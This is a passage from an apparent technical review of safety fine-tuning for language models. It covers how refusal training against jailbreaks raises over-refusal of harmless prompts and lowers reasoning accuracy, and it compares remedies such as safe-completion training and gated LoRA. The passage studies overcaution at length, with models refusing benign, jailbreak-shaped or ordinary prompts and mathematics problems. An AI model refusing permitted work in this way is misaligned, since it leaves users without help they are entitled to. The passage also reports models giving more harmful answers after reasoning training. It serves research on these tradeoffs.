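To settle the question, researchers would need a control set of harmless prompts matched to each new harm and each new attack. For chemical and biological harms, these could be ordinary questions about medicines and cleaning products, and for a new style of role-play, they would be harmless requests in the same style. Researchers would test the model on the harmful and harmless prompts before and after training, and compare $d'$ as well as the ASR. If $d'$ rises on harms and attacks left out of training, the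 model has learned something general about harm, but if only $c$ falls, it has just become more cautious.

A second control would test whether the subject of the training matters. Nikolić and colleagues have already trained models to refuse mathematics questions. Researchers could train a helpful-only model the same way and then ask it about weapons. If it refused as often as a model trained to refuse harassment, little of the protection would come from what the harassment examples taught about harm.

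## How much does over-refusal rise?

Over-refusal can rise sharply when the training set contains only jailbreaks and safe answers to them. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such a set and cut the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to 2.1%. However, refusals of benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%. Adding an equal number of benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks to the training set lowered these refusal rates to 49.0% and 14.3%, but raised the ASR to 5.1%.

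### Choosing prompts by how often they work

Gupta and colleagues chose their training prompts by looking at where the model itself failed. They drew 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from the training portion of WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each one. Three classifiers (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) labelled every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two of them agreed that it was. The harmful rate of a prompt $p$ is then

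$$hr(p) = \frac{\text{number of harmful answers to } p}{64}$$

A jailbreak that draws 16 harmful answers has a harmful rate of 0.25.

The researchers kept the 2,388 of 5,000 prompts that had a harmful rate above 0 and below 1. They excluded 2,607 prompts that never drew a harmful answer, because there was no failure to correct, and five that always drew one, because there was no safe answer to learn from. For each remaining prompt, they randomly picked one of the model's own safe answers as the training target. A safe answer can be a refusal or a harmless response to the jailbreak, but the later jump in refusals suggests that most of the targets were refusals.

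They then trained the model with LoRA on five different sets:

- Hard: the 1,194 eligible jailbreaks with the highest harmful rates, all above roughly 9%.
- Random: 1,194 jailbreaks drawn at random from the eligible pool.
- Control: 1,194 plain harmless prompts, each with an answer sampled from the model.
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard jailbreaks, alternating with an equal number of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts and helpful answers to them.
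- Random-Mixed: the Random jailbreaks, alternating with the same benign prompts.

Each set uses only the harder half of the eligible pool because there was little to gain from training on the easier half, where about three quarters of the prompts had drawn at most three harmful answers out of 64. Gupta and colleagues chose this cut-off after seeing the rates of harmful answers, which they acknowledge is a weakness.

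### What happened to refusals

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. WildGuardMix is a separate public collection that also contains jailbreaks, harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, and ordinary harmless prompts. The mixed sets are twice as long as the others, so they have their own control.

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts refused, WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts refused, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless prompts refused |
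|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Control, double length | 13.6% | 5.0% | 30.5% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

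The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on the hardest half of its own pool of 2,488 prompts, changed even more. Its ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 20.1% to 1.1%. Its refusal rate rose from 14.3% to 90.0% on WildJailbreak's benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and from 5.1% to 55.1% on plain harmless prompts.

Other training mixes cause less over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeated the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues, who had found that over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples. Models trained on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary instructions refused somewhat more than 20% of prompts that only sounded toxic. The Hard set, by contrast, contained no harmless prompts.

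### What the Control row rules out

Any fine-tuning can disturb a model's earlier training, so some of the new refusals might have nothing to do with jailbreaks. Control, which used the same number of prompts and the same training settings as Hard, measures this effect. It raised refusals of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts by 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with about 60 for Hard, and barely changed refusals of plain prompts. Fine-tuning in general explains only a small part of the rise.

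Control training, which used only harmless prompts, also changed the models' attack success rate (ASR). On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, the 8B model's ASR rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. On WildJailbreak, the 3B model's ASR fell from 20.1% to 11.8%, for no obvious reason, so the jailbreak examples can't account for all of the 3B model's improvement.

The comparison doesn't show what causes the over-refusal, because Control differs from Hard in several ways. Control's prompts are harmless and not written like jailbreaks, and its answers are mostly helpful. The over-refusal could come from Hard's harmful subjects, its jailbreak style, or its many refusals. Separating these causes would require another control with plainly worded harmful requests and the same kind of refusals.

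### How firm the figures are

Gupta and colleagues tested two small models from one family and trained each version once. They did not test accuracy, so the study cannot show whether the models also became worse at mathematics or factual questions.

A single classifier, WildGuard, labeled the refusals, so its mistakes affect every refusal rate in the table, although they could hardly account for a rise of 60 points. WildGuard had also screened the helpful answers for the mixed sets, and the three classifiers that selected the safe training targets later graded the tests. The models were therefore trained on answers that these classifiers had already accepted, and other judges might find more harm.

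The refusal rates also come from a small test. *WildTeaming at Scale* gives the number of benign test prompts that resemble jailbreaks as 250 in its main text and 210 in its appendix. The percentages that Gupta and colleagues report fit 210, which would mean refusals rose from 47 prompts to 176. With 210 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, not counting variation between training runs.

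The attack success rates are for one attempt per prompt, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. In the original sampling, almost half of the 5,000 jailbreaks produced at least one harmful answer in 64 tries. The researchers did not repeat that test after training, so it is uncertain how well the 2.1% rate would hold against an attacker who tries repeatedly.

### Why the model learns the style

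In the Hard set, every prompt looks like a jailbreak and every answer is safe. For example, one training prompt might hide the question about the neighbour's house in a long story about a retired burglar, with a refusal as the target. A harmless prompt in the same style could ask the burglar which lock to buy. The set contains no harmless prompts like this, so training doesn't penalise the model for learning to refuse both.

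Training tends to make a model rely on a prompt's superficial cues, such as formatting and alarming words, even though learning to recognise harmful intent would lower the loss just as well. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to simplicity bias, the tendency to learn easy cues first. These cues are easier to learn because they look much the same from prompt to prompt, while intent depends on how the whole request fits together.

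Once the style of a prompt is enough to give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, training barely raises that probability, and almost no training signal is left for the model to learn about intent. Liu and colleagues compare this to an effect called gradient starvation.

They present the argument as an intuition, and it concerns reasoning models and cues other than role-play. But their reinforcement learning runs fit it: between about 40 and 100 steps, refusals of harmless prompts kept rising although the reward had almost levelled off.

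The earlier *WildTeaming at Scale* includes the control that the newer study lacks. It fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary instructions, with refusals removed, and added different parts of WildJailbreak.

| Safety data added | Harmful jailbreaks: ASR | Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts refused | XSTest harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Plain harmful requests | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
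| Harmful jailbreaks | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful jailbreaks and jailbreak-shaped benign prompts | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| All of these, plus plain harmless requests | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

The second and third rows isolate the effect of prompt style. The harmful jailbreaks in WildJailbreak are disguised versions of its plain harmful requests, and the data set pairs both with the same refusals. Only training on the jailbreak versions made the model refuse harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, so the harmful subjects and the refusals cannot explain the effect by themselves.

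The third row also helps explain why refusals of plain prompts rose sevenfold after training on the Hard set. Training on harmful jailbreaks alone did not raise refusals on XSTest, probably because the 300,000 ordinary instructions still taught the model to answer plain questions. The Hard set had no such examples.

### The same shortcut with single words

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed in a controlled experiment that a model can also tie refusal to a single word. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In the first version of the training data, the answers to the harmful requests explained the danger without a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that." They then made five more versions, each adding the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 answers whose prompts contained one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money",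 "steal" or "shoot").

They tested every version on 50 harmless questions for each word. For each word, the table compares the model that had learned to refuse at it with the average of the four models trained on other words.

| Word in the harmless question | Answered, stock refusal tied to this word | Answered, stock refusal tied to another word |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 76% | 82.5% |
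| Money | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 72% | 88.5% |

The answer rate dropped for every word, by about 11 percentage points on average. With only 50 questions per word, the drops for "kill" and "money" amount to about three questions each and could be chance. All five versions also answered fewer questions about money than the starting version, which answered 60% of them, so some of the caution spread beyond the chosen word.

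Kim and Kim also examined which words in a harmless prompt most influenced how the model began its answer. They removed words one at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. For the model trained on stock refusals followed by explanations, the most influential words in 79 XSTest prompts were risky-sounding in 61% of cases and uninformative in 30%. For the model trained on explanations alone, the most influential words carried the meaning of the request in 99% of cases. They sorted the words by hand, so the exact shares depend on their judgement, but the difference is very large.

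A fixed opening in the safety data may increase over-refusal even if the opening itself is not a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation in the safety data, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as the 39% with stock refusals. The opening appeared only in the safety answers, so the model could easily learn to associate it with alarming words. It could also learn to associate the opening with jailbreak styles such as role-play.

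### What the benign lookalikes change

Adding benign prompts written like jailbreaks to the training data means that style no longer perfectly predicts refusal. Half of the long role-plays now get helpful answers, so the model can lower its loss further only by using the content of the request. The Hard-Mixed set contains the same jailbreaks in the same order as the Hard set, so the two can be compared directly. On the 8B model, the extra prompts cut refusals of WildJailbreak's benign lookalikes from 83.8% to 49.0% and refusals of plain prompts from 32.0% to 14.3%. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1%.

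The mixed models refuse less than the others but also let more jailbreaks through, so Gupta and colleagues go too far in calling their tradeoffs strictly better. Comparing them with the original model is more useful. Per 100 prompts of each kind, the Hard-Mixed model gives about six fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks than the original, but refuses about 27 more jailbreak-shaped benign prompts and about ten more plain benign ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often users send each kind of prompt.

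Results were less encouraging on WildGuardMix, the second test collection. Hard-Mixed lowered the 8B model's attack success rate only from 3.2% to 2.9%, and Random-Mixed raised it to 4.4%. Both trained versions refused far more of the collection's harmless prompts than the original model did. The 3B model became safer on both collections, but after Hard-Mixed training it still refused 66.2% and 72.5% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks in the two collections, and 19.0% of plain harmless prompts.

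Measures from signal detection theory show that all three trained models are more inclined to refuse than the original 8B model, and that none is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. This ability, measured by $d'$, is about 2.0 for the original model, 1.0 after Hard training, 1.7 for Hard-Mixed and 1.9 for Random-Mixed. The calculation counts every harmful WildJailbreak prompt that did not get a harmful answer as a refusal. This may overstate the original model's $d'$, because the model may have given harmless answers to some jailbreaks without refusing them, so the true fall in $d'$ may be smaller.

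Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model's size limits how well it can learn the distinction, since the 3B model kept more of its unwanted refusals. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B model from *WildTeaming at Scale* refused only 2.8% of the benign lookalikes after training on both kinds of jailbreak-style prompt, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Its larger training set, with 50,000 prompts of each kind instead of about 1,200, may have helped, as may starting from a pretrained model that had not already been trained to refuse.

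The harmless examples seem to limit over-refusal best when they closely resemble the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues trained their uncensored Llama 3 with the closest harmless versions of the harmful prompts, it refused 21% of ordinary requests from a chat data set. With two looser sets of rewrites, it refused 55% and 60%. However, the ASR on a separate test of harmful requests was higher with the closest versions, at 8.0%, than with the looser ones, at 3.5% and 4.2%.

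### Why the hardest prompts cut both ways

In the mixed sets, choosing the hardest jailbreaks rather than random ones made both models safer but less helpful. Hard-Mixed had a lower ASR on WildJailbreak than Random-Mixed, by 2.8 points for the 8B model and 3.4 points for the 3B model. Its refusal rate on jailbreak-shaped benign prompts was also 11 to 19 points higher across both collections. The two selections showed no consistent difference on plain harmless prompts.

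This is partly because training changes a model most where the target differs from what the model would have written anyway. A safe target differs far more from the model's usual response when a jailbreak usually succeeds than when it works once in 64 tries, so the hardest prompts push the model more strongly towards refusal. Their wording may also reveal the least about their purpose, which would leave the jailbreak style as the most obvious cue.

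Gupta and colleagues instead suggest that the broader random selection teaches the model to make finer distinctions. The 8B results partly support this, since $d'$ is higher for Random-Mixed than for Hard-Mixed. For the 3B model, however, $d'$ is about 1.4 with either selection, so the hardest prompts seem only to have made it more cautious. Training order may also have contributed. The Hard prompts ran from hardest to easiest and the Random ones were shuffled, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of prompts.

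## How much accuracy is lost?

The loss ranges from too small to measure to more than half of a model's accuracy. The largest losses occur in reasoning models trained only on short refusals. In the best-known experiment, training on 1,000 such refusals lowered average accuracy on three hard tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, while training on 1,000 refusals that included reasoning lowered it to 56.3%. Several other studies report losses of five points or less, some of which could be due to chance.

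### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models to refuse harmful questions and measured how much worse the models became at hard problems. They call this loss the safety tax. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that other researchers had trained to reason.

They compared two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they built for the experiment, every example has the same chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other set is a sample from SafeChain, whose chains of thought contain several paragraphs of reasoning about why someone might ask and what harm could follow. Neither set contained harmless questions. The researchers trained all of the model's weights and went through each set five times.

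AIME24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of 1,000 direct questions that received harmful answers. The experiment did not include jailbreaks.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
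| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate on all three tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but also protected much less, so we can't use the two sets to compare how much accuracy is lost with and without reasoning at the same level of protection.

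Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model, using GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of each by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered it by only 1 point for the DeepSeek model and by 8 points for the other, LIMO. SafeChain also didn't reduce LIMO's share of harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

### Why short refusals might cost so much

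Accuracy probably drops because short refusals teach the model to stop reasoning early. In every DirectRefusal example, the chain of thought ends after six words. Training on these examples makes an early end more probable, and the set has no long solutions to mathematics problems that would penalise stopping early there. If the model learns to stop early on all problems, it would answer a competition problem without working it out.

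The GPQA scores fit this account. After DirectRefusal, the DeepSeek model fell from 55.6% to 40.4%, the same score as the chat model, as if the refusal training had undone its reasoning training. The other two models scored about five points below the chat model, so they must have lost something besides the gains from reasoning training.

Fine-tuning can stop a reasoning model from completing its chain of thought even when the training data contains no refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model completed its chain of thought for 249 of 288 harmful requests. After LoRA training on harmless instruction data, it did so in at most 50 of 676 test answers. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training on safety examples with no chain of thought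 either failed to improve safety or damaged reasoning. Examples with short chains of thought protected about as well as those with long ones.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, propose a different cause for the damage, which is training a model on text that differs from what it would write itself. In their experiments, the smaller s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% accuracy on four tests before safety training. Its average fell to 18.5% after training on DirectRefusal, 40.7% after STAR-1 and 21.1% after R1-ACT.

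R1-ACT doesn't fit the first explanation well, because its examples contain reasoning about whether a request is harmful. But most of them end with a statement that no further thought is needed and a blank answer, which could also teach a model to stop.

Stronger evidence comes from having s1.1-7B rephrase the DirectRefusal examples before training on them. Average accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 18.5% without rephrasing. In the published example, the rephrased chain of thought is still a single sentence, "For safety, I must not answer this question," so brevity can't explain the whole loss. The rephrasing probably varied the wording, and a model may pick up a habit more easily from a sentence that never changes. Counting how many words each model writes before answering a mathematics problem would help separate these explanations.

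### Cases where little was lost

Other experiments with reasoning models found much smaller changes. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested STAR-1 on three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. *AdvChain* (2025) trains models on chains of thought that go wrong and are then corrected. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses safety examples that the model generated itself.

| Safety training | Model | Average accuracy |
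|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% → 43.5% |
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 65.5% → 61.5% |
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion | 73.4% → 68.7% |
| AdvChain | DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 60.6% → 59.7% |
| AdvChain | Qwen3, 4 billion | 73.8% → 72.7% |
| ThinkSafe | Qwen3, 4 billion | 74.5% → 77.2% |

The STAR-1 rows average five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, and the AdvChain rows average three tests of mathematics and programming. Protection does not always reduce accuracy. The ThinkSafe model improved on its reasoning tests while its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%.

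Fine-tuning on the same 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered accuracy by an average of 1.1 points in their creators' experiments, by 2.5 to 4.7 points in Sun and colleagues' experiments, and by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The teams used different models, tests and training settings, so a developer cannot look up one fixed accuracy loss for a data set.

### How small a loss can a test detect?

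Suppose a model answers about half of 1,000 independent questions correctly, and after safety training its score is 1.5 points lower. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $n$ is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}+\frac{0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

Accuracy dropped by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 2.9, so the drop by itself is weak evidence of a real loss in accuracy.

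This formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Usually both models answer the same ones, and most questions are easy for both or hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes the noise they share. If $b$ is the share of questions that the model got right only before training and $c$ the share it got right only afterwards, the loss is $b-c$ and its standard error is

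$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the model lost 35 questions and gained 20, the net loss is still 1.5 points, but the standard error is only 0.74 points, so the loss is barely statistically significant. If it lost 115 and gained 100, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the same net loss could easily be due to chance. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the two overall scores, so papers should report the results for each question, or at least $b$ and $c$.

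Scores on small tests need particular care because a few answers can change them substantially. Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points. The smallest STAR-1 model's AIME24 score fell from 30.0% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems that accounts for more than half of the drop in its five-test average. In the *Safety Tax* experiment, SafeChain lowered the model's AIME24 score by 10 points, or three problems. Over all 728 questions, the model gave 38 fewer correct answers with SafeChain, about 2.7 standard errors even without pairing, so that loss is probably real. With DirectRefusal it gave 268 fewer, far too many to be due to chance.

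A model that samples its answers can also get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from the noise from the choice of questions. When two different models were compared on MATH500, the noise from the questions was typically less than half the prediction noise. Averaging several answers to each question is therefore useful in addition to pairing. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

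Xie and colleagues' results include an example of such noise. When they trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with a low-memory version of LoRA, five of its eight accuracy and safety scores were identical to the original model's, so the training apparently changed the model very little. Its GPQA score still rose by 3.5 points, and its MATH500 score fell by 2.6.

Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the loss in accuracy, or zero if accuracy rises. Averaging this tax over separate tests turns noise into an apparent loss, because chance gains are recorded as zero and can't offset chance losses. With a standard error of 2.2 points, a model whose ability had not changed would show an average tax of about 0.9 points.

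Testing the same two models more carefully can't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Both Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, and in both studies GPQA accuracy fell to about 35%. But MATH500 accuracy fell to 48.8% in one study and 74.4% in the other. Differences in how they ran the test may explain part of the gap.

### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

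An accuracy test compares the model's answer with a key. A refusal doesn't match the key, so it normally counts as wrong even if the model could have solved the problem. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-r)\,a$$

A model that can solve 80% of the problems but refuses one in ten at random scores 72%. The refusals lower its score by eight points even though its ability is unchanged.

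Over-refusal could explain some of the worst accuracy losses. *RAJ-PGA* (2025) reports that DirectRefusal lowered a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on school science questions from above 95% to about 60%. The model's score would fall by the same amount if it refused 37% of the questions and answered the rest as accurately as before. Such refusal rates are possible, since the uncensored Llama 3 that Xue and colleagues trained refused 96% of school mathematics problems.

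A drop in score can often be explained by either worse reasoning or more refusals. After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B's score on GPQA fell from 39.9% to 25.8%. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed instead of reasoning would score about 25%. A model that refused 35% of the questions and answered the rest as well as before would score about 26%.

Over-refusal on XSTest does not predict how much accuracy these models lose. The version of s1.1-7B trained on DirectRefusal had an average accuracy of 18.5%, and the version trained on STAR-1 had 40.7%, although both avoided over-refusal on about half of the XSTest prompts. The R1-ACT version avoided it on 81% of the prompts, but its accuracy was only 21.1%. Refusing prompts that sound dangerous is different from refusing mathematics problems, so the most useful check is to count refusals on the accuracy test itself.

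### Over-refusal and accuracy in the same models

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured over-refusal and accuracy in chat models before and after five kinds of defensive training. The kind closest to moral SFT is augmented refusal training (RT). Its examples contain the beginning of a harmful answer followed by a refusal, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has started to answer.

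The other four change the model's internal calculations during training. CAT and LAT disturb the prompt's representation or the hidden states, and train the model to behave safely anyway. DeepRefusal blocks the main hidden-state pattern that produces refusals. Coalson and Hong's own method, fail-closed alignment, repeatedly finds such a pattern, blocks it together with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them.

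The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. ASR is averaged over six jailbreaks, and general accuracy over six tests of reading and reasoning. MT-Bench grades conversations from 0 to 10.

| Defence | ASR | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | General accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 72% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RT | 2.2% | 30% | 57.0% | 5.0 |
| CAT | 8.8% | 20% | 59.2% | 5.2 |
| LAT | 1.3% | 10% | 54.9% | 4.7 |
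| DeepRefusal | 1.9% | 60% | 58.6% | 5.2 |
| Fail-closed | 1.0% | 46% | 57.9% | 5.5 |

After RT, the model answered 15 of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, down from 36, while its general accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. CAT made it refuse even more of these prompts, yet its accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much these defences increase over-refusal.

One reason is that ordinary test questions rarely sound dangerous. The RT model answered 96.6% of 1,000 everyday instructions. Researchers also often score multiple-choice tests by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, so it can't refuse. MT-Bench requires written answers, and RT lowered Llama 2's score on it by a full point.

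RT had quite different effects on the other four models:

| Model | ASR | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | General accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 61.2% → 59.1% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 61.2% → 45.5% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 67.5% → 51.4% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 68.4% → 64.2% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

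Gemma 2 9B showed the opposite pattern from Llama 2. It lost 16 points of accuracy but still answered every harmless XSTest prompt, so a general reluctance to answer probably didn't cause the drop. It also gained little protection against jailbreaks.

The XSTest column covers only 50 prompts, so each is worth two points and small differences mean little. Fail-closed training also used the other 200 harmless XSTest prompts as examples, which probably improved its score on the remaining 50. It used no examples from the accuracy tests.

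### Reasoning training can weaken safety

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe, as Yong and Bach's work on self-jailbreaking showed. In the *Safety Tax* experiment, training the Qwen chat model to reason raised its share of harmful answers from 16.7% to between 29.5% and 60.4%, depending on the reasoning data.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) reported a broader comparison of chat models with reasoning models derived from them. Reasoning training raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.8% to 70.8%. But in models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's output, the share of harmful test requests handled safely fell from 80% to 20%.

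The effects varied with the training method and the measure. SFT on chains of thought raised an average toxicity score from 17.7% to 41.9%, while learning from a stronger model raised it only to 20.3%. Learning from a stronger model also made models less likely to reveal private information. When the prompt included examples that encouraged disclosure, the leak rate fell from 96.5% to 49.7%.

Reasoning models can be safe if their developers train them well. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, but it warns that later training and learning from another model's output can weaken safety.

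## Can the costs be lowered without losing the protection?

Several remedies lower over-refusal, and a few also reduce harmful answers. Most of the clear gains come from tests of a single attack, topic or model, and some remedies reduce accuracy instead. One remedy adds harmless prompts written like jailbreaks to the training data. Others change the training goal, when the safety weights act, or only the prompt.

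### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI changed the goal of its safety training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is harmful, then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Their example is a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's refusal-trained model o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering calculation, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information.

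The new method, safe-completion training, begins with SFT. The researchers give a reasoning model each prompt with the relevant safety policy, and it produces a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. They then discard unsafe answers, remove the policy from the prompts, and train on the remaining examples.

Reinforcement learning follows, and most of the difference from refusal training lies there, so the results are not evidence about SFT alone. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), and the reward is their product:

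$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose someone asks how to get into an absent neighbour's house. The scores in this example are invented. Instructions for breaking in might get $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that suggests calling whoever keeps the spare key might get $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours the most useful answer that the policy allows.

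Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled pair was meant to differ only in safety training. The safe-completion model was safer than the other on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones. In the other pair, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models also differ in many ways besides safety training.

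People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also rated answers from the controlled pair. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

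The gain in helpfulness is harder to interpret than the gain in safety. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so a refusal with suggestions scores higher even if the user can't do what they wanted. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and offered a checklist for suppliers, which would help a licensed operator less than o3's full answer. OpenAI had also relaxed its policy on wrongdoing to allow general information that it previously prohibited, and this may account for some of the gain. The controlled safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit acts. The paper gives no attack success rate (ASR) on a standard jailbreak test, so its results can't be compared with those for moral SFT.

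Tests by others suggest that models often fail to find a middle ground between refusing and answering fully. In *RefusalBench* (2026), the later GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of dual-use biology prompts outright and partly answered only 6.8%. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images, found that the GPT-5 family gave safe completions most often, but only 7.9% of the time on average. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that a minor rewording could change a model's behaviour, and that abstract answers could still be unsafe.

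One campaign group disputes the gain in safety. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises a statement by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT gave significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o. The group blamed safe-completions. OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, not with GPT-4o, so both findings could be correct. GPT-5 and GPT-4o also differ in more than their safety training, so the group's comparison can't show that safe-completions caused the increase.

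### Applying the safety weights only when a prompt looks harmful

Ordinary LoRA training adds the same matrices to the model's calculations for every prompt, so training on refusals can also change its answer to a mathematics problem. ERR, the defence that Chua and colleagues proposed, adds them in proportion to how harmful the prompt appears. A probe reads the hidden state partway through the network and gives a harm score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. In later layers, the weights become

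$$\tilde{W}(x) = W_0 + \big(g(x) + \epsilon\big)\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the original weight matrix, $BA$ is the product of the two small LoRA matrices, $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $\epsilon$ is a minimum strength the developer can set. If $g(x)$ and $\epsilon$ are both zero, the model computes exactly what it did before safety training.

Chua and colleagues first trained the probe, penalizing any score above zero on harmless prompts. They then froze it and trained the LoRA matrices. If they had trained both together, the model could have kept the harm score low instead of learning safer answers.

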